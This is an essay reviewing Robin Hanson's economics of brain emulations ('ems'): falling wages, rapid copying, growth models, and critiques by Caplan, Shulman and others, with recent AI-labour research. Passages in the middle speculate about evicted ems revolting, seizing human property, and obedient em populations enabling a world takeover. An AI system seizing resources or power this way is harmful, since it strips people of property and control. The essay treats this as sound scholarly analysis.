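# Robin Hanson's "The Economics of Brain Emulations" and the early em economy

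## The 2009 chapter and its case for an economics of future technology

*The Economics of Brain Emulations* (2009) is a six-page book chapter by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one. Since 1994, Hanson has been asking what would happen to an economy in which people could make ems cheaply. His answer is that wages would fall close to the cost of running a copy, the number of copies would increase rapidly, and output would grow far faster than it ever has. In the chapter, he uses ems to argue more broadly that economists should work out the social consequences of specific technologies that do not exist yet.

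The chapter is on pages 150 to 155 of *Unnatural Selection*, a collection edited by Peter Healey and Steve Rayner (2009) and published by Earthscan. The book grew out of "Tomorrow's People", a conference on life extension and human enhancement that the James Martin Institute held at Oxford's Saïd Business School in March 2006. Several of the book's ten parts have one-word questions for titles, such as "Longer?" and "Happier?". Hanson's chapter almost certainly closes the part called "Smarter?". That part is 29 pages long according to the contents list, and *Brain-Boosters* (2009), by Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, which plainly belongs there, is on pages 129 to 141.

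The conference showed the gap that Hanson complains of. One participant, Chris Newfield (2006), noticed in *Nano-Punk For Tomorrow's People* that many talks followed the same plot. The speaker presented a grave problem, granted that it had social causes, and then offered a technological solution. Audience members would object that the social questions had dropped out. The anthropologist Mary Douglas warned that enhancement research would one day end up as scrap if researchers forgot that humans are social animals. Newfield wanted more culture and government in the discussion, while Hanson, who also attended, wanted to add economics. Notes from the event, *Launch of James Martin Institute, Oxford University (2006, March)* (2009), record Hanson remarking from the floor that the debate kept drifting into abstractions and that people had already doubled their lifespan once.

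### The argument about method

Hanson opens, according to the chapter's abstract, by arguing that technologists can sometimes foresee specific devices in fair detail but judge their social effects by a layperson's intuitions. They are therefore poor judges of which technologies will matter most. Economists, he argues, understand the social world professionally and could use simple mathematical models to forecast much better than by extending a trend line. But they are amateurs about what engineers can build. They dismiss large technical changes as silly science fiction and so leave specific future technologies out of their projections.

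Someone could fill the gap by taking one technology as given and applying ordinary economics to it. The abstract covers only this argument about method. The account of the em economy here comes from Hanson's other writings, chiefly a 1994 essay, a 1998 growth model and a 2008 magazine article.

The IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, has a good example of how economics can change the ranking of technologies. Hanson points out that radical nanotechnology, the ability to build things with atomic precision, would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 per cent of American output. Wages took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. A machine that could do most people's jobs would therefore matter far more than one that could make any object, even though the latter would impress an engineer more. The arithmetic is crude because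 it assumes today's pattern of spending, which a very cheap input can change. Still, a technologist working from intuition would be unlikely to make this comparison.

Hanson had made much the same complaint about a decade earlier in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, an undated web essay whose newest listed work is from October 1998. According to Hanson, writers and readers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known physics, work out starships and virtual reality carefully but then attach "laughable economic assumptions" to them. Economists do talk about the future, and some earn a lot by guessing the next hot technology. When they look further ahead, they ignore particular technologies and write about aggregate processes that they assume will continue much as now. Hanson calls the gap between these groups an "unfilled niche".

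In the chapter, economists stay away from the subject because they misjudge what is feasible, while in the essay, scholars do so to protect their reputations. Rigour is hard to achieve there, according to the essay, and scholars avoid being associated with the wishful thinkers who dominate the subject. If the essay is right, better engineering knowledge would not be enough to bring economists in, since a scholar could think ems feasible and still not want to be seen writing about them.

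The only example Hanson cites of such work by others is Elhanan Helpman's 1998 collection on general purpose technologies, which are innovations like the steam engine or electricity that can affect a whole economy. The other works he lists are his own. This supports his claim that the niche was nearly empty, though Helpman's book also shows that economists were willing to study drastic innovations, at least after they had happened.

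Hanson has a background in both technology and social science. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and a doctorate in social science. In a later talk, *The Age of Em*, he divides futurism into three kinds: projecting current trends, guessing which disruptive technologies will arrive and when, and supposing that a given technology has arrived and asking how the rest of the world would change. He thinks people neglect the third kind. In the summary of an Oxford lecture, *'Em Econ 101' The socio-economic impacts of emulation*, he says that those who do attempt it for ems drift towards visions of heaven or hell, or else invent a new economics for the purpose.

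In John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson defends spending effort on a scenario that may never come about. He argues that if the future deserves a hundred books on different scenarios, then any scenario with at least a one per cent chance deserves one of them. This modest standard justifies analysing the em economy, but not expecting it to come about.

### Can economics be stretched this far?

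In his review *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em* (2016), Paul Musgrave agrees with Hanson that the future is neglected, but notes that all the evidence about how human societies behave comes from the past. Hanson's solution to this problem is to use theory where there is no data. His conclusions therefore depend heavily on which theory he uses and what it assumes.

A reviewer in Washington Monthly doubts that social science can do this job, and appeals loosely to the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that history follows laws from which anyone could predict its course. That seems to miss Hanson's main claim, which is only that certain things would follow if cheap ems arrived. The reviewer's better objection is that Hanson assumes competition quickly drives societies towards efficient arrangements, which they often fail to reach. Hanson openly makes a similar assumption in a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary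 Society of Emulated Minds*. He says he will assume competitive markets with little regulation, because supply and demand is where economists predict best and because this gives a baseline for judging regulations. Those are sensible reasons for starting there, but they are not evidence that an em economy would be competitive or lightly regulated.

A reviewer for Econlib (2016) also objects that standard theories are "not enough to even get started", because everything depends on which people get emulated and no standard theory covers that. The reviewer expects people to copy the most robot-like humans and treat them as slaves, which would make most of Hanson's details wrong. But Hanson does have an economic account of who gets copied. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he says investors who pay for expensive scans would pick the people likely to be the most flexible, cooperative and productive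 workers, and he allows that these might turn out to be very docile. The two positions are closer than the reviewer's tone suggests. They still disagree about how human such workers would be, and so how much ordinary social science would apply to them.

### What an em is

The name for brain emulation has changed. Hanson's 1994 essay uses "upload", and his 2008 article often uses "robot". In a passage reprinted in *brain emulation*, a collection of book extracts, Randal Koene says he coined "whole brain emulation" in early 2000 to clear up a confusion. He says "mind uploading" better describes moving a mind from a brain to something else, while emulation means running its functions on another platform.

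Making an em would require a brain scan, models of each type of brain cell, and a computer. The scan must be fine enough to show the place and type of every part of every neuron, including the branches that receive signals and the synapses where cells meet, and it must also pick up chemical detail. The models must give a cell's output and the change in its internal state for any input. The computer must be big and fast enough to run all the cell models together. The builder would fit the scan to the models, connect the modelled cells as the originals were connected, and start the program.

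A little notation makes the division of labour clearer. Suppose that a cell of type *k* is in state *s* and receives signals *x* from its neighbours. The cell model is a rule *f* that gives the cell's next state and output:

(next state, output) = *f*ₖ(*s*, *x*)

Neuroscientists have to discover one rule for each type of cell. The scan supplies everything specific to the person: which cells there are, their starting states and how they are connected. Building the emulation doesn't require knowing how the brain stores a memory or understands a joke.

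Hanson explains this with a comparison to old software. Suppose a firm has a program that runs only on an obsolete computer. A programmer could watch the program run, guess how it works, and write a new one. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) adds that one can move software without understanding it, but only if one understands the language it was written in, which for a brain is its cell types. Designing artificial intelligence from scratch is closer to writing the new program, and in 1994 Hanson thought it might be much harder than emulation.

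The comparison makes the project look somewhat easier than it is, because people designed the old computer and its manual lists exactly what each instruction does, while no such manual exists for neurons. Hanson argues that a good enough model must exist because physical interactions are local and finite, and because brains keep working through small disturbances. A model can therefore miss some detail and still produce the right behaviour. He concedes that it may be hard to find. He also expects failures along the way, since early models that got something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

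By 2008, Hanson thought cell models were the slowest of the three requirements to develop, and he expected scanning and computing to be cheap enough within a few decades. His evidence for progress included a 2004 Stockholm University simulation of 8 million neurons. A human brain has about 85 billion, roughly ten thousand times as many, and simulating realistic brain activity is much easier than copying a particular person's brain.

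### Why a copy could hold a job, conscious or not

If an em responds to inputs as the original brain would, it can do what that person can do. A copy of a contract lawyer knows contract law from the start, with no childhood or law school to pay for. It also has the lawyer's wants, so an employer would have to give it some reason to work. An em needs a connection to the world, but in many trades a crude one would do. In 1994 Hanson suggested that early ems could write novels and do mathematics, and that most other trades would follow as artificial bodies and virtual reality improved.

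Hanson says in the 2008 article that such a copy would feel, but his economics does not rely on this. In the 1994 essay, he argues that an em will behave as though it has feelings, because it reproduces the behaviour of the person it was copied from. It will ask for a raise or turn down a dull assignment exactly as the lawyer would. Whether the em has an inner life does not affect the price of a contract, which depends on how many lawyers, human or em, can supply one and at what cost.

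People's *beliefs* about em consciousness could matter more, because they could shape the law. Voters who think ems are persons might give them rights or restrict copying. In 2008, Hanson considered several possibilities, from ems as legal slaves to free ems who rent their bodies and face eviction if they fall behind, and argued that his main conclusions about wages and growth would hold under any of them. He thought only severe worldwide enforcement could keep cheap ems out of the economy. This political claim is much less secure than the point about contracts.

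According to another Econlib post (2016), Hanson's neutrality is unconvincing because if he were really agnostic about whether ems are people, about half of his later book would concern biological humans, and only about 2 per cent does. This is fair as a criticism of emphasis, since whether an em economy would be good or bad surely depends on whether ems are conscious. But forecasting what contract lawyers would earn doesn't require an answer to that question.

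### The economic vocabulary

Hanson's models use only a few ideas. A machine is a *substitute* for a worker when it does the worker's task, and a *complement* when it makes the worker's task more valuable by doing other tasks better. The same machine can be both. Hanson's example is the mass-produced car of the 1920s, which lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised that of machinists and car designers. Whether machines raise or lower wages overall depends on which effect is stronger, and Hanson judged that complementarity had been stronger up to 2008.

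The *marginal product* of labour is the extra output from one more worker. If a workshop makes £900 worth of goods a day with nine workers and £980 with ten, the marginal product of the tenth is £80 a day. The owner will not pay the tenth worker more than that, and where employers compete, an owner who offers much less will lose the worker to a rival. Wages therefore tend towards the marginal product, which usually falls as more workers share the same tools and buildings.

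Hanson describes growth in *doubling times*. An economy that doubles every 15 years, his figure for the modern world, grows by about 4.7 per cent a year. A *growth era* is a long stretch of history in which the doubling time stays roughly constant, and he counts foraging, farming and industry as the three human eras so far.

A *subsistence wage* just covers the cost of staying in existence, which for a human means food and shelter and for an em means mainly computer hardware, energy, cooling and space. The 2008 article also lists the occasional spare part and a network connection. Economists call a situation *Malthusian*, after Thomas Malthus, when population grows faster than output and so pushes income per head down towards subsistence. If output doubles while the population quadruples, for example, the average income halves. Hanson (2016) stresses in *The Age of Em* that living at subsistence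 level is the historical norm, both for most humans before the industrial era and for almost every animal.

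## How copying workers lowers wages and multiplies the population

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson explains the em labour market using the example of a contract lawyer who is already an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, Hanson assumes that she is indifferent to having more people like herself around, and that she keeps her job, spouse and possessions while the copy starts without them. She will plausibly agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Since the copy can practise law from its first day, this mostly depends on whether a lawyer's wage would cover some minimum standard of living.

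If the wage is well above that minimum, the copy can start out in debt. A lender pays for its computer, and the copy repays the loan from its earnings and still prefers existing to not existing. Later copies can be financed the same way. Each new lawyer lowers fees a little, and copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest that any capable em lawyer will accept.

### Why a few willing ems are enough

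Hanson concedes that most ems might refuse such offers, but this matters little because a willing em can be copied. Suppose that a hundred lawyers become ems. Ninety-nine won't copy themselves for less than $60,000 a year, and one would do it for $5,000. A human lawyer that cheap could fill only one post and would barely affect the rest of the profession, but the em can fill every post for which someone will build a computer. The other lawyers must match her price or lose their clients. The profession ends up with more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them her copies, and many of the original lawyers have no work.

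Hanson's argument that copying lowers wages requires enough ems willing to copy themselves that they can't conspire. A family of copies with no rivals could limit its own numbers to keep its fees up, and Hanson expected some families to try. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Econlib reprints, he again assumes that enough ems will copy themselves and that they have not organised against competition.

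Other obstacles only slow the process. People learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, so a labour market takes time to absorb newcomers. Early ems would lack good bodies, so they would compete with programmers before janitors. A million copies of one mind may also think too much alike for creative trades. A lack of trained ems would not protect a trade for long, since lenders would fund training for any job whose wage exceeded the em's minimum by enough to cover the cost.

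Total wealth rises throughout, because lenders have no reason to fund a copy that can't produce more than it costs to run. Wealth per em falls because copies multiply faster than everything else they need. Suppose the stock of buildings, machines and land is fixed, and output is proportional to *L*^0.6, where *L* is the number of workers. Ten times as many workers then produce about four times as much (10^0.6 ≈ 4), and the wage falls to about 40 per cent of its old level. The owners of the buildings, machines and land receive 40 per cent of output, so their income also rises about fourfold.

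Hanson doesn't regard the fall in average income as a loss to the ems. Parents accept a lower income per head when they choose children over leisure, and an em who copies herself makes a similar choice, except that her copy remembers making it.

### The wage rule

Hanson later gave a more exact account of where wages would settle, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. Competition pushes the pay for a job down until it covers only the computer, each copy's share of the training bill, and any extra reward needed to bring a second capable em into the trade. In symbols:

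*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *c*

Here *h* is the yearly cost of hardware, *T* is the cost of training one em, *n* is the number of copies, and *c* is the extra payoff. In an invented example, hardware costs $2,000 a year and training costs $500,000, which the investor wants back within one year. For now, *c* is zero.

| Trained copies | Training cost per copy | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | $52,000 |
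| 1,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.50 | $2,000.50 |

When a million copies share the cost of $500,000 in legal training, the training adds fifty cents to each copy's wage. This would remove most of the reason skilled people earn more than unskilled ones. In the *Age of Em* passage, Hanson infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer be the expensive option.

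Hanson gives no figure for the last term, *c*, which matters more than its place in the formula suggests. Once someone has paid for the training, another copy costs only $2,000 a year to run. If two investors each own a trained lawyer, each can gain clients by undercutting the other until the wage is $2,000, and then neither recovers the $500,000 training cost. An investor who foresees this won't train the second lawyer. Software firms face the same problem, and Hanson expected em labour in some trades to sell, like software, for well above the cost of one more copy. Wages near subsistence are therefore more likely in large trades with several competing families than in small ones that a single family could dominate.

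### How selection changes what ems want

Few people today who could become productive ems would work for bare subsistence. If values stayed fixed, copying would stop once no capable em thought another copy worth making at the going wage. Hanson expects values to change, because ems willing to copy themselves at lower wages would make more copies, which would share their values.

Hanson thinks the same selection pressure acts on humans, but slowly. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century, and a minority like that could eventually become the majority. But the modern rise in incomes has lasted only about a dozen generations, and the world changes faster than such selection can work.

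Ems can multiply faster than humans, who need more than a century for five generations, because copies don't have to grow up. Suppose one em out of a group of a thousand makes copies so readily that its line grows tenfold in each round, while the other lines double. After five rounds, its line has 100,000 members and the others have about 32,000 combined.

Investors want borrowers who will repay, so they would speed this up by seeking capable people whose values are already extreme or easy to change. In the long run, Hanson expects selection to favour ems who earn the highest return on everything they spend, including what they spend on leisure. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and eventually so would those who copy themselves recklessly because they enjoy the company. Attitudes to death would also shift, because an em who regards the end of a recent copy as no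 worse than forgetting a drunken party can take profitable risks that others refuse.

### Would the ems be docile slaves?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, objected that investors would copy the most robot-like people. In a June 2016 post for Econlib, he described them as humble workaholics with hardly any personal life.

A month later, Caplan argued that most ems would effectively be slaves. He expected humans to feel little sympathy for them and to control which brains were copied and how the copies lived. Caplan thinks that, law and morality aside, a selfish owner's only reason to treat workers better than slaves is not knowing what they can do. If an owner threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the top tenth, nine-tenths of them die. Copying would let the owner learn what ems can do by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death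 incentives, then demand the same output from all the others under threat of pain.

Hanson replies that most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work. He says the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan answers that research on motivation covers workers who can quit, and points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and delivered a bomb quickly. That is one case, and those scientists also had privileges, patriotism and stolen American designs. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's July post, argues that ems running much faster than humans would experience a human owner's daily inspections as three or four years apart. The owner would have to rely on em managers, who might well sympathise with their staff.

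Hanson had already come close to Caplan's view. In the IEEE Spectrum article he wrote that if docile minds proved the most productive, the workforce might be "trillions of copies each of a few very docile human minds". They still disagree about whether docility and high ability go together, and nobody has evidence on that for ems. The dispute matters far more for what em life would be like than for the wage prediction, which holds either way. A slave em needs the same $2,000 of hardware as a free one. Hanson's remark to io9 that slavery offers little profit near subsistence follows from this, since an owner would have hardly any wage to take.

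### Eviction and families that act as one

An em that can't pay for its hardware loses it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, asked in 2008 whether ems would accept this, in an exchange reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Shulman imagines a server farm with millions of copies of Alice, an expert in one programming language. When a new language displaces it, copies of Bob, who know the new one, can outbid the Alices for the hardware. Shulman asks whether the Alices, who know they will be evicted, would comply or would use politics and violence to take capital from its owners, perhaps with allies who expect the same fate.

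He concludes that human owners will probably lose their property if nobody can make the Alices comply. But if somebody can, the same methods of control could let one government build an obedient em population and take over the world.

Hanson replies that poor societies have accepted starvation, slavery and the killing of the unproductive elderly, mostly without totalitarian rule. To prevent revolts, he suggests that lenders could fit hardware with devices that disable it on default, replace obsolete ems gradually, train each family in several skills so that it never faces eviction all at once, or guarantee a cheap retirement at slow speed. He compares repossessing an em's body to repossessing a car. The historical cases show that people can come to accept such deaths, but poor societies also had revolts, and few of their victims ran the systems on which their masters depended. Retirement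 seems the most promising of his suggestions. It would add to *h* and so lift wages slightly above bare running costs.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, went further and argued that competition would favour families whose members willingly die for the family. Such a family could save an em at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when it tired. Shulman thinks this might multiply output on short tasks several times over. The family could also test training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Where small advantages decide who can afford hardware, families like this would outbid ems who cared about their own survival. They could also avoid excess copying without patent law, and so keep the profits from their improvements. This restraint would directly affect wages, because it would let a disciplined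 family keep *c* high wherever rivals could not match it.

In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answers that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies that adapt to different jobs drift apart, and there is no easy way to merge what they have learned. A family that keeps restarting one mind avoids the drift but gives up much of the innovation. Property and contract already provide most of the gains from coordination, he argues, and ems could agree to the terms of their lives, including how they end, before they are copied. He allows that em organisations might be somewhat larger than human ones. Hanson's argument about scale is stronger, since Shulman doesn't show why loyalty within a family should extend to a whole civilisation. But Shulman could still be right that self-sacrificing families would win many markets, even if none of them spans the world.

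### Human workers and the rising sea

Hanson's 2008 article compares the tasks in an economy to a landscape partly covered by sea. Humans do the tasks on high ground, such as gourmet cooking, machines do those underwater, and the two are equally good at tasks on the shoreline. The water rises as machines get better or cheaper. Human wages can rise with it, because the tasks still left to humans become more valuable. But ems would have close to human abilities on most tasks, so most of the land would be a wide plateau, and a small further rise in the water would flood nearly all of it at once.

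Humans might keep some jobs. Rich people may want real humans to serve and entertain them, and wages for those jobs could rise. If machines take over every job, Hanson expects wages too low for most humans to live on.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies much the same case with AI in place of ems. It models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. A human then earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. This is close to Hanson's wage rule, yet Restrepo concludes that total wages would be higher than before such AI existed, even though labour's share of income falls towards zero. He reasons that a group of workers could always separate from the AI economy and produce as people did before, so if the market is efficient, they must earn at least that much by staying in it.

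The two economists can agree that wages track the rental price of computing and still disagree about how low that price goes. In Restrepo's model, only computing power and human skill are scarce, so a computer keeps its value however many others there are. If land or energy is also scarce, each additional computer is worth less, and workers must compete with computers for those resources. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AI to expand their supply. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and land rents combined would still rise, though a worker who owns no land might not benefit.

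Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI, a research group, focuses on scarce resources. He thinks innovation may keep wages up for many years. But innovation must eventually slow, while the number of artificial workers can keep growing, and land could become worth more for computers than for farming. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He also rejects the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, because that principle implies that humans can gain from trade, but the gain may not buy enough food.

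Both models assume, as Hanson does, that machines can replace humans in all work. The result changes if machines are weaker substitutes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms can swap AI for workers. When the elasticity is above 1, more AI lowers labour's share of income, but wages fall only when it is above about 3. For an em that could do everything its original could, the elasticity would be infinite in most jobs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that if even one essential physical task resists automation, labour can keep a fixed share of a growing economy. One of Hanson's dry peaks could therefore support many workers if the economy can't do without it.

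Today's AI is still below the plateau. In the most extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would have been, and wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower, while other wages grow faster. The number of artificial workers may not be the constraint for long. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading AI agent at once.

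The economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, whom Dwarkesh Patel interviewed in June 2026, also discuss a "relational sector" of work that customers want a human to do, such as that of doctors, artists and personal services. *What Will Be Scarce?*, a summary of an essay by Imas, reports an experiment in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent and that of AI-generated art by 21 per cent. It also notes that Starbucks decided that cutting baristas had been a mistake. This evidence gives some support to Hanson's peaks but doesn't settle how many people could live on them, because Restrepo's model also leaves such jobs to humans and still caps their pay at the cost of automating the work.

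### People who own little

In 1994 Hanson claimed that almost everyone *could* be better off. Lenders would collect a large part of em wages as loan repayments, and humans who owned shares in the lenders would gain more from those shares than they lost in pay. By 2008 he had added that the wealth of people who owned property or firms that supply machines would grow about as fast as the economy. A small stake would then be enough to live on.

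That works for someone whose wealth is spread across all kinds of capital, as Hanson's example assumes. But most people's main asset is their ability to work, which loses its value, and people with no savings gain nothing from high returns. Hanson advised diversifying early, such as by selling a share of one's future wages for other assets. But buyers who also expect ems will pay very little for future wages, so this protection is available only while most investors doubt that ems are coming. He told io9 that humans without assets "may or may not get charity", and that the charity might be a chance to become an em.

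Owners would also have to hold on to their property. Caplan calculates that if each generation of fast-living ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be around 40 per cent. He is less worried than this suggests because he believes ems would be docile. Hanson offers shared laws and social ties between ems and humans as "a reasonable hope", but not a guarantee.

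In 1994, Hanson proposed taxing ems and their copies and giving the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose. He noted that if each em counts as a person, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. He also admitted that political systems often fail to reach deals that would benefit everyone. The claim that nearly everyone could gain is best read as a claim about the size of the total gain. Who gets it depends on prior ownership and politics.

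### Could the law stop it?

Hanson argues that only "global and draconian enforcement" could keep out cheap ems, because people would evade weaker measures. A ban in one country would move the industry to another. A minimum wage would tempt employers to run hidden copies, and the temptation would grow the further the minimum was above the market wage.

Hanson's point about evasion seems overstated. A few thousand secret ems would hardly affect the price of legal work. Pushing wages down to subsistence would take an enormous number of ems, and he pictures them in a few huge, hot cities full of hardware and cooling pipes, which an inspector could easily find. A tax would also be easier to maintain than a ban, because it leaves the business profitable. In the earlier example, a tax of $3,000 a year on each em would raise the break-even wage for a million copies from about $2,000 to about $5,000.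 Most humans could not live on that, but the tax revenue could support them.

Competition between countries is a more serious problem. Shulman agrees that a strict country would fall behind, but he suggests that rival governments could staff joint inspection teams with copies of ems that each side trusted, and restore them regularly to their original state so that nobody could corrupt them. This might make a global treaty easier to enforce than any existing one, though countries would have to agree on it before the least regulated one had pulled too far ahead. An economy that doubles every 15 years leaves time for years of negotiation, but if the em economy doubled every month, a country that waited one year would face a rival whose economy had grown to about 4,000 times its earlier size.

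## Why an em economy would grow so fast

An economy that doubled every month would grow about 180 times as fast as today's. Hanson reaches similar figures in two separate ways. He works out how an economy would grow if it could manufacture its own workers, and he extrapolates from the history of growth without referring to ems.

The IEEE Spectrum article gives three causes of faster growth by the first route. Firms could make a machine worker in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a person, and Hanson estimates there that this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has also long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so if most workers were computers, the cost of a worker would fall just as fast. Finally, a larger computer sector would have more people using and studying computers, which should make computers improve faster still. The machines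 need only match people at most mental tasks and don't have to become any smarter after that.

### A growth model with machine workers

Ten years earlier, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had put the first two causes into a standard growth model. The model covers any machine that can replace a worker, with uploads as one example. Output is

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

*Y* is yearly output and *A* is the general level of technology. *M* is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and *K* is all other capital, including buildings, roads and education. *L* is labour, the sum of human labour *H* and machine labour *U*. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, one per cent more labour raises output by about a quarter of one per cent. *P*, the computer price, is the amount of output needed to make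 one more unit of *M* or *U*.

While *P* is high, nobody builds machine workers. The human wage is then α*Y*/*H*, which rises with output per person. Eventually *P* falls so far that a machine worker would earn as much as an ordinary computer of the same cost. Investors then start building machine workers, and the wage begins to follow the price of computers.

If ln′*Y* stands for the growth rate of *Y*, and likewise for the other symbols, steady growth is

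ln′*Y* = (ln′*A* + α̃ ln′*H* − γ̃ ln′*P*) / (1 − β − γ̃)

The top line adds up the outside sources of growth: better technology, more people and cheaper computers. (Since *P* is falling, ln′*P* is negative, so subtracting it adds to growth.) The bottom line accounts for reinvestment. Extra output buys more capital, which produces more output, and this effect is stronger when a larger share of production comes from things that output can buy.

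Before machine workers arrive, α̃ equals α and γ̃ equals γ. After they arrive, humans are a negligible part of the workforce, so α̃ drops to zero and γ̃ rises to α + γ. Labour can then grow faster than the human population, because investors can buy more of it at a falling price.

Hanson chooses values he considers conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with the human population growing by 1.5 per cent a year, technology by 1 per cent, and computer prices halving every two years. He also tries a case in which jobs that only humans can do keep a share of 0.05.

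| | Before machine workers | After | After, with some human-only jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top line | 0.021 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| Bottom line | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |

Without human-only jobs, wages halve every two years, along with computer prices. The wage is α*Y*/*L*, so the workforce *L* must grow at the growth rate of output *Y* plus the rate at which wages fall. That is about 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 a year, which doubles the machine population roughly every ten months. After ten years, output would be about 90 times as large, each worker would earn 1/32 as much, and there would be about 2,900 times as many machine workers.

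### How much depends on the parameters

Nearly all of the 45 per cent comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling once machine workers arrived, the formula would give 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3 per cent, which is no faster than before. If prices halved every four years, growth would be about 25 per cent.

Other assumptions would give faster growth. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70 per cent. He points out that raising each exponent by a fifth, while keeping growth before machine workers about the same, cuts the later doubling time to under six months. If the exponents added up to one, the denominator in the growth formula would reach zero, and growth would keep accelerating even with constant computer prices. The conclusion that growth would speed up is much more secure than the estimate of an eighteen-month doubling time.

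The third cause appears in a variant of the model where technology improves with experience. When the human share of production falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. Such a small change shouldn't matter so much, and I wouldn't trust any forecast that depended on it.

The simple model also assumes that machines become suitable for every human job at once. In a more gradual version, computers first take over the jobs where humans have the smallest advantage. In Hanson's example, the human advantage over computers is three times as large for a job three-quarters of the way up this ranking as for one a quarter of the way up. If output per person also grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years. With a thousandfold difference and growth at the old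 pace, the same change takes about 21 years. A narrow spread in human advantage fits ems, as in Hanson's picture of the flooded plateau, much better than it fits AI that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

### Bottlenecks

Hanson's production formula allows plenty of one input to make up for a shortage of another without limit. Its elasticity of substitution is 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that the elasticity between tasks is well below 1, and use 0.3. Every task is then a "weak link" that can hold back the rest. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, output would be multiplied by

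(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. For a third of the economy, roughly their figure for all cognitive work, output rises by just under a fifth when σ is 0.3 and by half when σ is 0.5. As σ approaches 1, Hanson's case, the gain becomes infinite.

There is some evidence against Hanson's value. His formula fixes the share of income that goes to ordinary computers, but the newsletter Future Economist reports the economist Charles Jones's observation that the share going to IT equipment rose in the 1990s and then fell, because prices dropped faster than use grew. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats Jones's point that a modern desktop has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. American income per person has nevertheless kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. This is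 less damaging, because Hanson's model also predicts little effect while computers do only a small part of the work.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

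*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects at least 30 per cent growth by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

Ems would remove many of the bottlenecks Jones and Tonetti have in mind. An em with a suitable body could do the last few tasks that ordinary AI could not, because the person it was copied from could. But ems can't create land or ore, and some processes take time however many workers there are. Cheaper chips don't make electricity cheaper, and 2,900 times as many machine workers would need a great deal of it unless each used far less. Shortages like these would weaken Hanson's growth forecast but strengthen his wage forecast.

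### The historical argument

Hanson also estimates em growth from past growth eras. Our hunting ancestors increased from about 10,000 to 4 million over roughly 2 million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and industrial output doubles about every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times faster in the transition to farming and 60 times faster in the transition to industry. Hanson concludes in the 2008 article that after another such transition, the economy would double in "a week to a month".

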